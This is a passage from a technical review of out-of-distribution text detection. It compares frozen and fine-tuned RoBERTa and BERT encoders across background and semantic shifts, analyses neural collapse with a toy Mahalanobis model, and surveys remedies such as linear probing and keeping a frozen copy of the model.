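The frozen model detected unfamiliar text better than the fine-tuned model on all eight pairs, whichever objective the fine-tuned model used. Even with the best of the three objectives, the fine-tuned model's detector for newsgroup posts accepted about a quarter of the RTE texts, while the frozen model's detector accepted none. The gap was largest for the background shift between long and short film reviews. On that pair, the frozen model's performance depended partly on the score, with an FPR95 of 0.4% for the Mahalanobis distance and 21.0% for the nearest-neighbour score.

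A contrastive method that Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2021 closed the gap on some pairs. Uppaal and colleagues report that, with 20 Newsgroups as the familiar data, its FPR95 was 1.5% on SST-2 and 0.5% on both Multi30K and CLINC150, but 31.2% on RTE and 38.3% on NewsCategory. So how much fine-tuning hurts detection depends on the training objective as well as the data.

Most of these figures come from single runs. For two pairs, Uppaal and colleagues also report averages over three runs and conclude that their results are stable. But all 48 averages for the fine-tuned models match the single-run figures to three decimal places. Independent runs would almost never agree so closely, so the averages give little idea of the real variation. In a separate experiment on the contrastive loss, with what appear to be the same settings, the FPR95 on RTE was 34.9% instead of 24.8%. Variation of this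 size makes it unsafe to rank the three objectives, but it is too small to explain the frozen model's lead.

### Detection during training

Uppaal and colleagues also measured detection after each pass through the training data. The next table gives the AUROC for three pairs after fine-tuning with cross-entropy. The last pair divides NewsCategory into familiar and unfamiliar topics, so it is a near shift.

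| Familiar → unfamiliar | Score | Frozen | 1 pass | 10 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups → RTE | Mahalanobis | 1.000 | 0.961 | 0.945 |
| | Nearest neighbour | 1.000 | 0.934 | 0.922 |
| | Softmax probability | – | 0.757 | 0.833 |
| IMDB → SST-2 | Mahalanobis | 0.996 | 0.951 | 0.893 |
| | Nearest neighbour | 0.967 | 0.894 | 0.865 |
| | Softmax probability | – | 0.699 | 0.781 |
| NewsCategory → new topics | Mahalanobis | 0.550 | 0.829 | 0.887 |
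| | Nearest neighbour | 0.816 | 0.927 | 0.924 |
| | Softmax probability | – | 0.739 | 0.844 |

On the two far shifts, the distance scores got worse with training. The decline was steeper for the task-adaptive model, whose Mahalanobis AUROC on RTE fell from 0.955 after one pass to 0.919 after ten, with a low of 0.913 after the seventh.

The timing of the damage also differed between the pairs. With cross-entropy, the FPR95 on RTE rose from 22.1% after one pass to 28.5% after ten, while on IMDB it rose from 25.4% to 61.8%. Stopping after one pass would therefore have prevented more than half of the damage on IMDB but only a small part of it on RTE.

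Between the first and tenth passes, softmax probability improved on all three pairs, while the distance scores declined on the far shifts. The decline is therefore specific to distances in the embedding space and does not mean that the whole model got worse at distinguishing the two kinds of text. Both distance scores still outperformed softmax probability after ten passes.

### New topics from the same source

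The result reverses on NewsCategory, where Uppaal and colleagues used some topics as familiar classes and others, including sports, travel and education, as unfamiliar ones. In their main results, the Mahalanobis AUROC was 0.550 for the frozen model, close to chance, and 0.877 for the model fine-tuned with cross-entropy.

The second figure may be a copying error. The cross-entropy and contrastive rows for this pair are identical in all eight columns, although the two objectives gave different results on every other pair. The pass-by-pass results give 0.877 for the contrastive loss but 0.887 for cross-entropy, which suggests that the contrastive row was pasted over the cross-entropy one. The conclusion is the same with either number.

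The size of the improvement depends much more on the score. With the nearest-neighbour score, the frozen model had an AUROC of 0.816, so it already distinguished familiar from unfamiliar topics to some extent. Fine-tuning raised this to 0.927 after one pass, and further training added nothing. Detection was still far from reliable after ten passes of cross-entropy training, when the FPR95 was about 48% with the Mahalanobis distance and 49% with the nearest-neighbour score.

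### Sorting the results by kind of shift

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features*, tested whether the kind of shift explains the reversal. They built four pairs of datasets that differ mainly in background and four that differ mainly in classes. The background shifts included two datasets for detecting toxic language, one of tweets and one of Wikipedia comments (Jigsaw). They used RoBERTa-base and averaged the results over five random seeds. The table gives the FPR95 before and after fine-tuning.

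| Familiar → unfamiliar | Mahalanobis, frozen | Mahalanobis, fine-tuned | Nearest neighbour, frozen | Nearest neighbour, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Background shifts** | | | | |
| SST-2 → IMDB | 0.0% | 91.3% | 0.0% | 87.9% |
| IMDB → SST-2 | 1.5% | 47.8% | 1.5% | 56.8% |
| Tweets → Jigsaw | 44.4% | 88.5% | 33.1% | 83.7% |
| Jigsaw → tweets | 73.7% | 96.3% | 80.0% | 95.6% |
| **Semantic shifts** | | | | |
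| NewsCategory → new topics | 90.1% | 58.2% | 84.6% | 56.5% |
| AG News → new topics | 87.6% | 64.1% | 81.9% | 60.6% |
| ROSTD → unsupported queries | 31.3% | 1.1% | 18.5% | 0.7% |
| CLINC150 → unsupported queries | 73.3% | 12.3% | 70.7% | 13.5% |

Fine-tuning made detection worse in all eight comparisons on background shifts and better in all eight on semantic shifts. The experiment confirms Uppaal and colleagues' result on IMDB and SST-2, and it adds the frozen RoBERTa figures that Podolskiy and colleagues did not report. On CLINC150, the detector accepted about one sixth as many unsupported queries after fine-tuning as before.

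Fine-tuning on SST-2 or on either toxicity dataset removed nearly all of the Mahalanobis distance's ability to detect background shifts. At a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar texts, it accepted close to 95% of unfamiliar ones, as a score with no information about novelty would. The frozen model also did poorly on at least one background shift, accepting almost three quarters of the tweets when Jigsaw was the familiar dataset.

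The same trade-off appeared in two other encoders. These are the average FPR95 values for the Mahalanobis distance:

| Model | Background, frozen | Background, fine-tuned | Semantic, frozen | Semantic, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 60.6% | 85.1% | 75.0% | 33.1% |
| RoBERTa-base | 29.9% | 81.0% | 70.7% | 33.9% |
| RoBERTa-large | 58.7% | 83.3% | 83.6% | 34.6% |

The three models performed almost equally well after fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, they differed by up to 31 percentage points on background shifts, and the larger RoBERTa did worse than the smaller one. So RoBERTa-base, the model Uppaal and colleagues chose, was the one of the three that best supported their argument that fine-tuning may be unnecessary.

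### BERT on news and film reviews

A smaller experiment shows that the frozen model is not always better when the dataset changes. In *Detecting out-of-distribution text using topological features of transformer-based language models*, Pollano, Chaudhuri and Simmons (2023) fine-tuned BERT-base for three passes to distinguish politics stories from entertainment stories in NewsCategory. These stories were the familiar texts. The unfamiliar texts were IMDB reviews, summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, and NewsCategory stories about business.

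Pollano and colleagues compared the first-token embedding with a description of BERT's attention patterns. An attention map records how strongly each token draws on every other token, and BERT-base produces 144 of these maps for each text. They turned each map into a graph in which strongly connected tokens lie close together. They then joined tokens at increasing distances and recorded the distances at which connected groups and holes appeared and disappeared. These topological features describe the pattern of connections but contain little information about the meaning of the words.

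The results below use the Mahalanobis distance.

| Unfamiliar texts | Features | Frozen AUROC | Fine-tuned AUROC | Frozen FPR95 | Fine-tuned FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB reviews | First token | 0.799 | 0.814 | 70.4% | 85.2% |
| | Topological | 0.940 | 0.950 | 11.2% | 12.4% |
| CNN and Daily Mail | First token | 0.897 | 0.949 | 44.5% | 20.8% |
| | Topological | 0.563 | 0.521 | 90.8% | 92.7% |
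| Business stories | First token | 0.638 | 0.885 | 87.8% | 42.4% |
| | Topological | 0.543 | 0.568 | 92.1% | 92.5% |

The first-token results on business stories fit the pattern for near shifts. On IMDB, fine-tuning raised the AUROC slightly but also raised the FPR95 by 15 points, so more reviews scored within the range of ordinary news stories. Pollano and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning made detection of IMDB reviews worse. This is true for a detector that must accept 95% of familiar texts, but the overall ranking, which AUROC measures, improved slightly.

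The CNN and Daily Mail summaries are the exception. They come from another dataset and so count as a far shift, yet fine-tuning cut BERT's FPR95 from 44.5% to 20.8%. One possible reason is that the summaries differ from the familiar stories mainly in subject, which the classifier had learned to encode. Another is that frozen BERT had a high error rate to begin with, whereas frozen RoBERTa accepted almost none of the texts from other datasets. The fine-tuned rate of 20.8% is within the range of 8.7% to 28.5% that Uppaal and colleagues found for 20 Newsgroups with cross-entropy. Fine-tuning can therefore look helpful or harmful on a far shift at the same final error rate, depending on the frozen model's error rate.

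Pollano and colleagues estimated the covariance matrix from only 1,000 texts, so the Mahalanobis results may be very noisy. But the nearest-neighbour score, which does not use the matrix, showed the same pattern. On the CNN and Daily Mail summaries, its FPR95 fell from 59.1% to 21.5% with fine-tuning.

### How much of the gain comes from a weak baseline?

Fine-tuning may look better than it is if the frozen model is tested with a poor embedding or score. Chen and colleagues compared embeddings on RoBERTa-base. Using the first token as the embedding, the frozen model had an average FPR95 of 70.7% on semantic shifts. Averaging the last layer's tokens lowered this to 56.4%, and averaging the tokens of the first and last layers lowered it to 47.5%. The fine-tuned model still did better, at 33.9%, but its lead shrank from about 37 points to 14. On background shifts, averaging raised the frozen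 model's FPR95 by about 6 points, but it still did far better than the fine-tuned model.

The choice of score also matters. On CLINC150, Ren and colleagues' relative distance closed about three quarters of the gap between frozen and fine-tuned BERT. Similarly, Janiak and colleagues found that, with the relative distance, some image models pretrained on a broader collection matched or outperformed versions fine-tuned on ImageNet.

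Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026) returned to frozen BERT in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*. They averaged its token vectors and used the marginal Mahalanobis distance, which needs no class labels. They compared the results with scores published in 2021 for BERT models trained further on the familiar texts, also without class labels. One of these models had continued training to fill in hidden words and had also been trained to distinguish the familiar texts from an auxiliary collection.

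The additional training made little difference. On CLINC150, the AUROC was 0.791 for frozen BERT and 0.821 for the best adapted model. With SST film reviews as the familiar text and other collections as the unfamiliar text, the figures were 0.965 and 0.981. By contrast, Podolskiy and colleagues' BERT-base, fine-tuned on the intent labels, had an AUROC of 0.973 on CLINC150. The test procedures may differ in detail, but the gap suggests that most of the gain on new intents comes from the labels rather than from further training on the text.

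Barkley and colleagues conclude that strong frozen models rival or outperform methods that use fine-tuning and class labels. Their text experiments do not establish this for intent data, because the adapted models they compared did not use class labels. The best frozen model they tested on CLINC150 had an AUROC of 0.903, below the 0.984 of Podolskiy and colleagues' fine-tuned RoBERTa, even though the frozen model was a generative model much larger than RoBERTa. They also did not repeat the comparison between frozen and label-trained encoders, so the evidence for the trade-off still comes from experiments from 2021 to 2023.

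### Do frozen models detect novelty or format?

Detectors may score almost perfectly on far shifts because the datasets differ in length, layout and source as well as in subject. Chen and colleagues note that IMDB reviews average 230 tokens and SST-2 reviews average 19. A detector could separate most of them by counting tokens. Newsgroup posts often contain email headers, quoted replies and signatures, which are absent from image captions and requests to a banking assistant.

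Chen and colleagues' own results give the objection some support. They used 20 Newsgroups and SST-2 as familiar datasets and took the unfamiliar texts from collections built for other tasks, such as translation and question classification. With the Mahalanobis distance, frozen RoBERTa was near-perfect only when newsgroup posts were familiar. Its average FPR95 was 0.01% in that case and 35.8% when SST-2 reviews were familiar. Fine-tuning made both results worse, raising them to 15.8% and 48.8%. Most of the unfamiliar texts were single sentences or short passages, so they were much closer in form to the SST-2 reviews than to the newsgroup posts.

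Evidence also suggests that detection gets worse as embeddings lose information about the form of a text. Chen and colleagues took embeddings from RoBERTa at several stages of fine-tuning on SST-2 and trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict sentence length and whether two neighbouring words had been swapped. As fine-tuning continued, both probes became less accurate and the AUROC for detecting IMDB reviews fell, while accuracy on SST-2 rose. We would expect this if the frozen model detects IMDB reviews partly by their length, although other features that help detection may have faded over the same period.

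Pollano and colleagues' topological features show that form alone can be enough to detect unfamiliar text. They gave an FPR95 of about 11% on IMDB reviews but did little better than chance on the news summaries, which resembled the familiar stories in length and sentence structure. The reviews they flagged most confidently included one full of long rows of dots and another that listed the viewer's reactions between asterisks.

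But an embedding can miss an obvious difference in form. Frozen BERT's first-token embedding missed most of the same IMDB reviews. Pollano and colleagues looked at the reviews with the lowest novelty scores and found that the nearest familiar texts were entertainment stories on similar subjects. For example, a review asking for more DVD releases lay closest to a news item about DVDs. In this case the embedding grouped texts by subject despite their different lengths and styles.

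Length also cannot explain all of frozen RoBERTa's success. Newsgroup posts and IMDB reviews are both often long, and Uppaal and colleagues cut every text off at 256 tokens, which removed any difference in length beyond that point. The frozen model still accepted only 1.2% of the IMDB reviews. Differences in layout, source or subject could still explain the result for this pair.

The test on new NewsCategory topics comes closest to holding form constant, because all the texts come from the same news site. Frozen RoBERTa's Mahalanobis AUROC fell to 0.550 on this test. The drop is consistent with the objection, but also with the view that frozen models group texts by broad subject, since two news topics are closer in meaning than a newsgroup post and an image caption. The nearest-neighbour AUROC on the same texts was 0.816, so the frozen model's representations contain at least some information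 about topic.

Whether a detector should react to form depends on its purpose. Chen and colleagues argue that rejecting texts after a background shift is a sensible precaution in safety-critical uses, because accuracy tends to drop significantly on such texts. But Arora and colleagues' SST-2 classifier was almost as accurate on IMDB as on its own test reviews, so the precaution is not always needed.

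Researchers could test the objection directly by matching the datasets for length and layout. They could cut IMDB reviews to the length of SST-2 sentences, or remove headers and signatures from newsgroup posts, and then repeat the comparison. If frozen RoBERTa still accepted almost none of the unfamiliar texts, format could not explain its advantage.

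## Why might collapse hide unfamiliar texts?

According to Uppaal and colleagues, the losses on far shifts occur because fine-tuning splits one domain cluster into class clusters, leaving texts from other domains in the gaps. Chen and colleagues instead attribute the losses to fine-tuning removing features that are irrelevant to the label but reveal where a text comes from.

Both explanations can be true, but they have different consequences. A text that falls between two tight clusters should be easy to detect, but one that has lost its distinguishing features can land inside a cluster.

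### A toy model of suppressed features

The following model is an illustration, not a measurement. Suppose one coordinate of the embedding records the source of a text, which has no bearing on the label. Familiar texts vary along it with a standard deviation of v, and an unfamiliar text is shifted by d. Fine-tuning multiplies the coordinate by a factor s between 0 and 1, but noise with a standard deviation of t stays the same. The shift then adds

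s²d² / (s²v² + t²)

to the squared Mahalanobis distance. With d = 5, v = 1 and t = 0.1, this contribution falls from about 24.8 at s = 1 to about 0.25 at s = 0.01. Without noise, s cancels out and the contribution is d²/v² = 25 for every s above zero.

Shrinking a coordinate therefore does not change an exact Mahalanobis distance, because the squared deviation along that coordinate and the variance that divides it shrink by the same factor. The unfamiliar text becomes undetectable only if fine-tuning erases the coordinate (s = 0) or if something else fails to shrink with it.

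Unfamiliar texts may be hidden by noise, such as differences in wording that affect the same coordinate. In the example, noise reduces the shift from 5.0 standard deviations to 0.5, and rescaling cannot undo that. Rounding has a similar effect. The 16-bit format bfloat16 stores numbers just above 1 in steps of about 0.008, so it would lose much of the detail in a coordinate that varies by only 0.01 around 1.

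The regulariser that detectors add to the covariance matrix to make it invertible may also hide unfamiliar texts. If the t² term is only an addition to the estimated variance, the embedding still contains the shift, and a smaller regulariser would restore the shift's weight. The shrinkage estimator adds a multiple of the average variance, so it does harm only when collapse shrinks label-irrelevant directions more than the rest.

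*Beyond the Class Subspace* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2026) makes the same argument for image classifiers. It shows that, with a regulariser λ, the component along the suppressed directions adds at most its squared length divided by λ to the distance. In the toy model, λ is t², so the limit at s = 0.01 is 0.0025/0.01 = 0.25, almost exactly the contribution calculated above. Scores that do not rescale directions are more vulnerable. Even without noise, the shift's contribution to the squared Euclidean distance falls from 25 to 0.0025, so differences along other coordinates easily outweigh it.

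A real network is not linear, so it may also shrink familiar and unfamiliar differences by different factors. If familiar variation shrinks to a tenth of its size while the foreign text's shift shrinks to a hundredth, the contribution falls from 25 to 0.25, even with no noise or regulariser.

### Where unfamiliar texts land

Collapse has the opposite effect on a text that lands between clusters. Suppose we add a second coordinate that separates two classes, with means at −4 and +4, and the unfamiliar text is at +1, 3 units from the nearest mean. If fine-tuning shrinks the scatter around the means by the factor s but doesn't move the text, the second coordinate adds 9/(s² + t²) to the squared distance.

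| Shrink factor s | Source coordinate, t = 0 | Source coordinate, t = 0.1 | Class coordinate, t = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 24.8 | 8.9 |
| 0.1 | 25 | 12.5 | 450 |
| 0.01 | 25 | 0.25 | 891 |

With two coordinates, a threshold of about 6 accepts 95% of familiar texts. The text at +1 becomes easier to detect as the clusters tighten. But if a text lands exactly on a class mean and differs from familiar texts only in its source, its score at s = 0.01 is 0.25, which is below the threshold, so the detector accepts it.

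This may explain why the kind of shift matters. A new class often differs from the familiar ones in features the classifier uses, so its texts may stay between the clusters. A background shift mostly changes features the classifier ignores. Measurements on new NewsCategory topics fit the first part of this explanation. Uppaal and colleagues measured the average angle between texts and their nearest class mean, then subtracted the average for familiar texts from the average for unfamiliar ones. The difference grew from 0.1° in the frozen model to 12.2° after one pass of fine-tuning.

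For far shifts, however, detection should improve if the clusters tighten and foreign texts stay in the gaps between them. Since detection gets worse, foreign texts must move close to the clusters, or some familiar texts must lie in the gaps too. Chen and colleagues' two-dimensional plots suggest the first explanation for film reviews, because IMDB reviews are almost indistinguishable from the familiar ones after fine-tuning on SST-2. Such plots can distort distances, but the high error rate on this pair supports the same explanation.

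Misclassified familiar texts could fill the gaps between clusters. After one training pass on 20 Newsgroups, RoBERTa misclassified about 21% of the test posts. A threshold that accepts 95% of familiar posts rejects only 5%, so it must accept most of the misclassified ones, wherever they lie. If many of them lie between clusters, the detector must also accept unfamiliar texts there. This would hurt detection even if the embeddings had lost no information.

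### Does training erase the suppressed features?

Yang, Kar and colleagues consider a simple linear model in which training erases differences unrelated to the class. The inputs combine a class signal with an unrelated nuisance signal, and the classifier is trained with a penalty on large weights. Weights on the nuisance signal increase the penalty without improving the prediction, so they are zero in the best solution. A shift in the nuisance signal then leaves the representation unchanged, which corresponds to s = 0 in the toy model.

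Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, had earlier offered a more general proof based on mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. They assume that training finds a representation z of the input x that keeps everything needed to predict the label y and minimises

I(x; z) − β·I(z; y).

The first term penalises information about the input, and the second rewards information about the label. According to the proof, z contains no information about the domain features if they are independent of the class features and all the training data come from one domain.

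The proof depends on that assumption, which ordinary fine-tuning may not satisfy because it minimises a classification loss and may stop long before it has discarded everything irrelevant. Mutual information also depends on the inputs considered, so zero information across the training data does not determine how the network responds to values that first appear in foreign inputs. Yang, Kar and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments don't measure the information directly, and that detection could be poor even when much of it remains.

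Their results on images resemble those on text. They compared a frozen DINOv2, an image model pretrained without labels, with versions fine-tuned on ten single-domain datasets, such as satellite images or tissue samples. With the nearest-neighbour score, fine-tuning lowered the average AUROC from 0.996 to 0.910 on images from other domains and raised it from 0.651 to 0.758 on new classes.

Other image experiments suggest that much of the information survives collapse. In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five pairs, such as "airplane and dog", and trained a network on the merged labels until it collapsed into five clusters. Each cluster still contained two visible subclusters, even after 1,000 training passes. They then split every cluster in two without using the original labels and trained a linear classifier on the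 result. It recovered the ten original classes with 93% accuracy on test images, about as well as a network trained on all ten labels.

The differences within classes had become small but were still usable. The experiment doesn't show that the same holds for unfamiliar inputs, because the network had seen all ten kinds of image in training. *Beyond the Class Subspace* provides some evidence on unfamiliar images. In 38 of 40 comparisons using ordinarily trained networks, they had longer components outside the main class directions than familiar images did, so the networks had not completely erased the difference.

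For text, weight decay is unlikely to erase much information. Uppaal and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00001 and a decay strength of 0.01. If the decay was decoupled, each step shrank the weights by one part in ten million, or about 1% over 100,000 steps. Any erased information must then be lost mainly through the updates that reduce the classification loss.

Layer normalisation could also shrink features without erasing them. It fixes the length of a hidden state before applying the learned gains, so the class directions can take up more of that length only if other directions take up less. If the class directions grow from almost nothing to 90% of the squared length and all other components shrink in proportion, those components fall to √0.1, or about 0.32, of their original size. The contribution of the source coordinate in the toy model then falls only from 24.8 to 22.7. Shrinkage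 of this size would do little harm unless the noise were much larger than in the example.

### Distorted pretrained features

Kumar and colleagues argued in 2022 that full fine-tuning can distort pretrained features. According to *Beyond the Class Subspace*, they found that full fine-tuning could make a model less accurate on shifted data than a linear classifier trained on frozen features, even when it improved accuracy on familiar data. Their finding is about classifying shifted inputs rather than detecting them, but the same distortion could plausibly affect both.

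Distortion may begin with the first training updates. For a classifier with weights W and predicted probabilities p, the gradient of the loss with respect to an embedding is Wᵀ(p − y), where y is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. A new classifier's weights are random, so the first updates push the embeddings in largely arbitrary directions. Training the classifier first, with the rest of the model frozen, gives W useful values and reduces p − y before the embeddings start to move.

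Chen and colleagues tested this two-stage method on RoBERTa, along with two other ways of preserving pretrained features. One is RecAdam, an optimizer designed to limit how much a model forgets of its pretraining. The other gives the new classifier a learning rate ten times that of the rest of the model. The table shows the average FPR95 of the Mahalanobis distance.

| Training | Background shifts | Semantic shifts |
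|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 29.9% | 70.7% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 81.0% | 33.9% |
| RecAdam | 78.4% | 33.1% |
| Higher learning rate for the classifier | 76.2% | 31.6% |
| Classifier first, then full fine-tuning | 60.3% | 41.6% |

All three methods reduced the damage to detection of background shifts. This is stronger evidence for distortion than the falling probe accuracy on sentence length and word order, because Chen and colleagues changed the training procedure and saw detection change as predicted. But the two-stage method, which gave the largest improvement, also made detection of semantic shifts worse, so its model may have stayed closer to the frozen one in every respect. The other two methods slightly improved both averages. Chen and colleagues do not report how tightly the classes clustered under each method, so the results cannot separate the effect of collapse from that of distortion.

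### Stronger collapse and better detection in image models

Some results on images contradict the idea that collapse hides unfamiliar inputs. *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* compares the layers of VGG17, a convolutional network trained on 100 ImageNet classes. More collapsed layers were better at detecting unfamiliar images (correlation 0.77), but their embeddings were less useful for learning new classes (correlation −0.60). The detector was the energy score, which uses the classifier's outputs instead of distances.

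Layers differ in many ways besides collapse, so comparing similar networks is more informative. Every network in the next table has extra layers, called a projector, between VGG17 and its classifier. The main version of the projector has two layers with weights fixed as simplex frames, and it scales its embeddings to length 1. Lower NC1 means stronger collapse, and detection error is the FPR95 averaged over eight unfamiliar datasets.

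| Network | NC1 | Classification error | Detection error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main version | 0.393 | 12.6% | 65.1% |
| Trainable projector | 0.498 | 15.1% | 74.0% |
| No length normalisation | 0.579 | 12.7% | 68.9% |
| One fixed layer | 0.375 | 12.9% | 87.4% |

The main version and the one without length normalisation are the closest match, with almost equal classification errors. The more collapsed of the two has a detection error about 4 points lower. But the network with one fixed layer is slightly more collapsed than the main version, and its detection error is 22 points higher. A small vision transformer was also an exception to the trend, as the full method reduced its detection error from 90.2% to 83.2% while making it slightly less collapsed. Collapse may help detection, but the projector's design clearly matters in other ways too.

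Yang, Kar and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about single-domain data and call collapse "catastrophic" for detection. They fine-tuned a convolutional network to also predict the part of DINOv2's embedding that does not distinguish the classes. Variation then spread over more directions, and detection with the Mahalanobis distance improved. With a threshold that catches 95% of unfamiliar images, the share of familiar images wrongly flagged fell from 25.6% to 13.9% for other domains and from 70.1% to 59.1% for new classes. But the extra task also gives the network information from DINOv2, and the improvement may come from that rather than from the weaker collapse.

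The two papers used different scores and training data. ImageNet covers many kinds of scene and object, so features that reveal an image's domain may also help distinguish ImageNet's classes. If all the images are satellite photographs, those features do not help the classifier. Even within single-domain data, the degree of collapse does not reliably predict the error. Rock, a set of rock photographs, was the least collapsed of the eight datasets in *Beyond the Class Subspace*. Yet in *Domain Feature Collapse*, the Mahalanobis distance had an error of 44.2% on other domains when Rock was the familiar dataset, and only 3.8% when the heavily collapsed kidney-tissue dataset was. Rock has only about 1,550 training images, too few to estimate a covariance matrix well in 2,048 dimensions, so poor estimation may matter more here than collapse.

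### Which detectors suit which geometry?

In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) asked whether collapse predicts which detector works best. They applied 22 detection scores to convolutional networks trained from scratch and to fine-tuned vision transformers, using four familiar image datasets. For every pair of models trained in the same way, they compared the difference in eight collapse measures with the difference in how the scores ranked. The correlations ranged from 0.37 to 0.70 across four training settings. These correlations remained significant in all four settings after controlling for classification performance, and in three after also controlling for the dataset.

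These correlations mean that similar scores tend to work best on models with similar geometry, not that collapsed models are better at detection. In the strongly collapsed convolutional networks, scores based on class means and decision boundaries often did well. The fine-tuned transformers were only weakly collapsed, and their best scores often measured a residual, as ViM does.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier then used the collapse measures to choose a shortlist of scores for a new model, without using any unfamiliar images. When they fitted the method on one type of convolutional network and applied it to another, it reduced the average shortfall from the ideal choice by 55% to 80% compared with always using the best single score. For fine-tuned transformers, it did about as well as a random shortlist of the same size.

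### Do the image results carry over to text?

Collapse may help softmax probability as it helps the energy score, since both use the classifier's outputs. During RoBERTa's fine-tuning, softmax probability improved as a detector while the distance scores got worse on far shifts. An experiment that measured only the classifier's outputs would have missed the damage to distances. The VGG17 comparisons also have no frozen pretrained model as a baseline, so they cannot show whether collapse destroys something learned in pretraining.

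The detector-selection method has weaker support for language models because it failed to beat random selection on the fine-tuned transformers. These are the closest match to BERT and RoBERTa, which also start from pretrained weights and collapse only partly. It is reasonable to hypothesize that residual scores work well on such models for text, but ViM's mixed results on fine-tuned RoBERTa show that this does not hold for every dataset.

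Single-domain image data are a closer parallel to some text tasks. A sentiment classifier trained only on film reviews can do without almost all the features that mark a text as a film review, while a classifier of newsgroup topics relies on many subject features. Consistent with this, RoBERTa fine-tuned on IMDB was much worse at detecting SST-2 reviews as unfamiliar than RoBERTa fine-tuned on 20 Newsgroups was at detecting any of its seven unfamiliar datasets. However, IMDB and SST-2 are also more alike than the other pairs, which may contribute to the difference.

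### Isolating the effect of collapse

Among existing results on text, Uppaal and colleagues' IMDB experiments come closest to a controlled comparison. Adding the contrastive loss tightened RoBERTa's classes at almost the same accuracy, yet the Mahalanobis detector accepted more SST-2 reviews as familiar. These were single runs, however, and the contrastive loss may have changed which features the model kept as well as how tightly it clustered the texts.

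To isolate collapse, researchers would have to vary it while holding the data, accuracy and training length fixed. They could fine-tune the same RoBERTa model on the same texts for the same number of steps and add a penalty on variation within classes, with a different strength in each group of runs. To loosen the classes instead, they could use the regulariser from the VGG17 experiments. It scales each embedding to a vector u_i of length 1 and pushes it away from its nearest neighbour in the batch of N texts by adding the loss

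L = −(1/N) Σ_i log min_{j≠i} ‖u_i − u_j‖.

Comparing only runs from several random seeds with nearly equal test accuracy would show whether detection changes with collapse itself. The test should include texts that differ slightly from the training data and texts that differ greatly, and it should measure the spread of classes on held-out texts as well as training texts.

A second set of runs could test whether far detection suffers because the classes are tight or because the embedding has lost information. A penalty would tighten the classes while an additional task trained the model to keep predicting label-irrelevant properties, such as sentence length and word order, from the embedding. If far detection recovered at the same degree of collapse, it had probably suffered because those features were lost. If it stayed poor even though probes could still predict the features from the embedding,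 noise, regularisation or the position of foreign texts would be more likely explanations. Repeating the detection step with higher numerical precision and a smaller regulariser would help distinguish these explanations.

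## Can a classifier keep both its accuracy and its detection ability?

A bank's assistant needs the accuracy of a fine-tuned model, but frozen RoBERTa is often better at recognising texts from other sources. Stopping fine-tuning early limits the loss of detection ability on some far shifts. Researchers have also tried freezing the encoder, using representations from more layers and changing the training objective. Several of these remedies detect far shifts well without reducing accuracy. The evidence for near shifts is much weaker, because the gains are smaller or nobody has measured them.

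### Freezing the encoder

Linear probing trains a linear classifier on top of the encoder and leaves the encoder's weights unchanged. The embeddings stay the same, so distance scores work exactly as well as on the frozen model. Training also takes little compute. For the 20 topics of 20 Newsgroups and RoBERTa-base's 768-dimensional embeddings, the classifier has 15,380 parameters, compared with about 125 million in the whole model.

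Preserving detection ability through linear probing lowers accuracy. With the task-adaptive version of RoBERTa, Uppaal and colleagues reached 61% accuracy on 20 Newsgroups after 100 passes of linear probing, compared with 86% after ten passes of full fine-tuning.

The 61% may understate how much information about the topic the embeddings contain. Gradient descent can learn slowly when the inputs share a large common component, as frozen RoBERTa's embeddings do, and centring and rescaling them might help. The choice of token may matter too. Uppaal and colleagues used the first token, which has no special task in RoBERTa's pretraining, whereas BERT's pretraining uses it to judge whether one sentence follows another. Xu, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *Unsupervised Out-of-Domain Detection via Pre-trained Transformers*, suggest that this is why BERT's first token did better than RoBERTa's in their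 detection tests.

Linear probing can match fine-tuning when the pretrained model already encodes the distinction between classes. *Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026) studies a related task, detecting AI-written text from generators absent from the training data. A probe fitted to about 25 labelled texts per class scored 0.893 on these generators, compared with 0.831 for a model fine-tuned on about 30,000 texts. But the distinction between AI and human text was nearly one-dimensional in the models before fine-tuning. Sorting posts into 20 topics needs more directions, so the result may not carry over to topic or intent classifiers.

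### Tuning-free methods

A system can also classify text using the class means and covariance matrix from a distance score. It assigns a text to the class whose mean has the smallest Mahalanobis distance and rejects the text if that distance is too large. *ReMaD* does this with a frozen encoder and a reduced-rank inverse of the covariance matrix. It keeps the highest-variance directions that account for 99% of the variance within classes, or 95% if the variance is spread over a long tail of directions. The rule needs neither unfamiliar data nor a search over settings.

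The experiments used only image encoders. Across three encoders and four datasets, accuracy ranged from 73% to 97%, and the reduced-rank distance had a higher AUROC than the full Mahalanobis distance in 22 of 24 comparisons. The gain was about 0.01 or less on every dataset except ImageNet. The accuracy baseline matched images with captions instead of fine-tuning a classifier, so the experiments don't show how much accuracy the method loses.

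Barkley and colleagues tested 59 combinations of frozen model and task, including some with text. They compared the marginal Mahalanobis distance with ReSCOPED, which uses a lightweight diffusion model to estimate how typical an embedding is of the familiar data around it. Both detectors improved with better pretrained representations, and the gap between them disappeared as the representations scaled up. The choice between them may therefore matter little with a strong frozen model. Neither assigns labels, so an assistant would still need a classifier.

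### A frozen copy beside the classifier

An operator can also classify with the fine-tuned model and detect unfamiliar text with the original pretrained model, which leaves classification accuracy unchanged. A second RoBERTa-base takes up about 500 MB at four bytes per parameter, and running both models on each message roughly doubles the computation. The models can run at the same time, so the customer need not wait twice as long.

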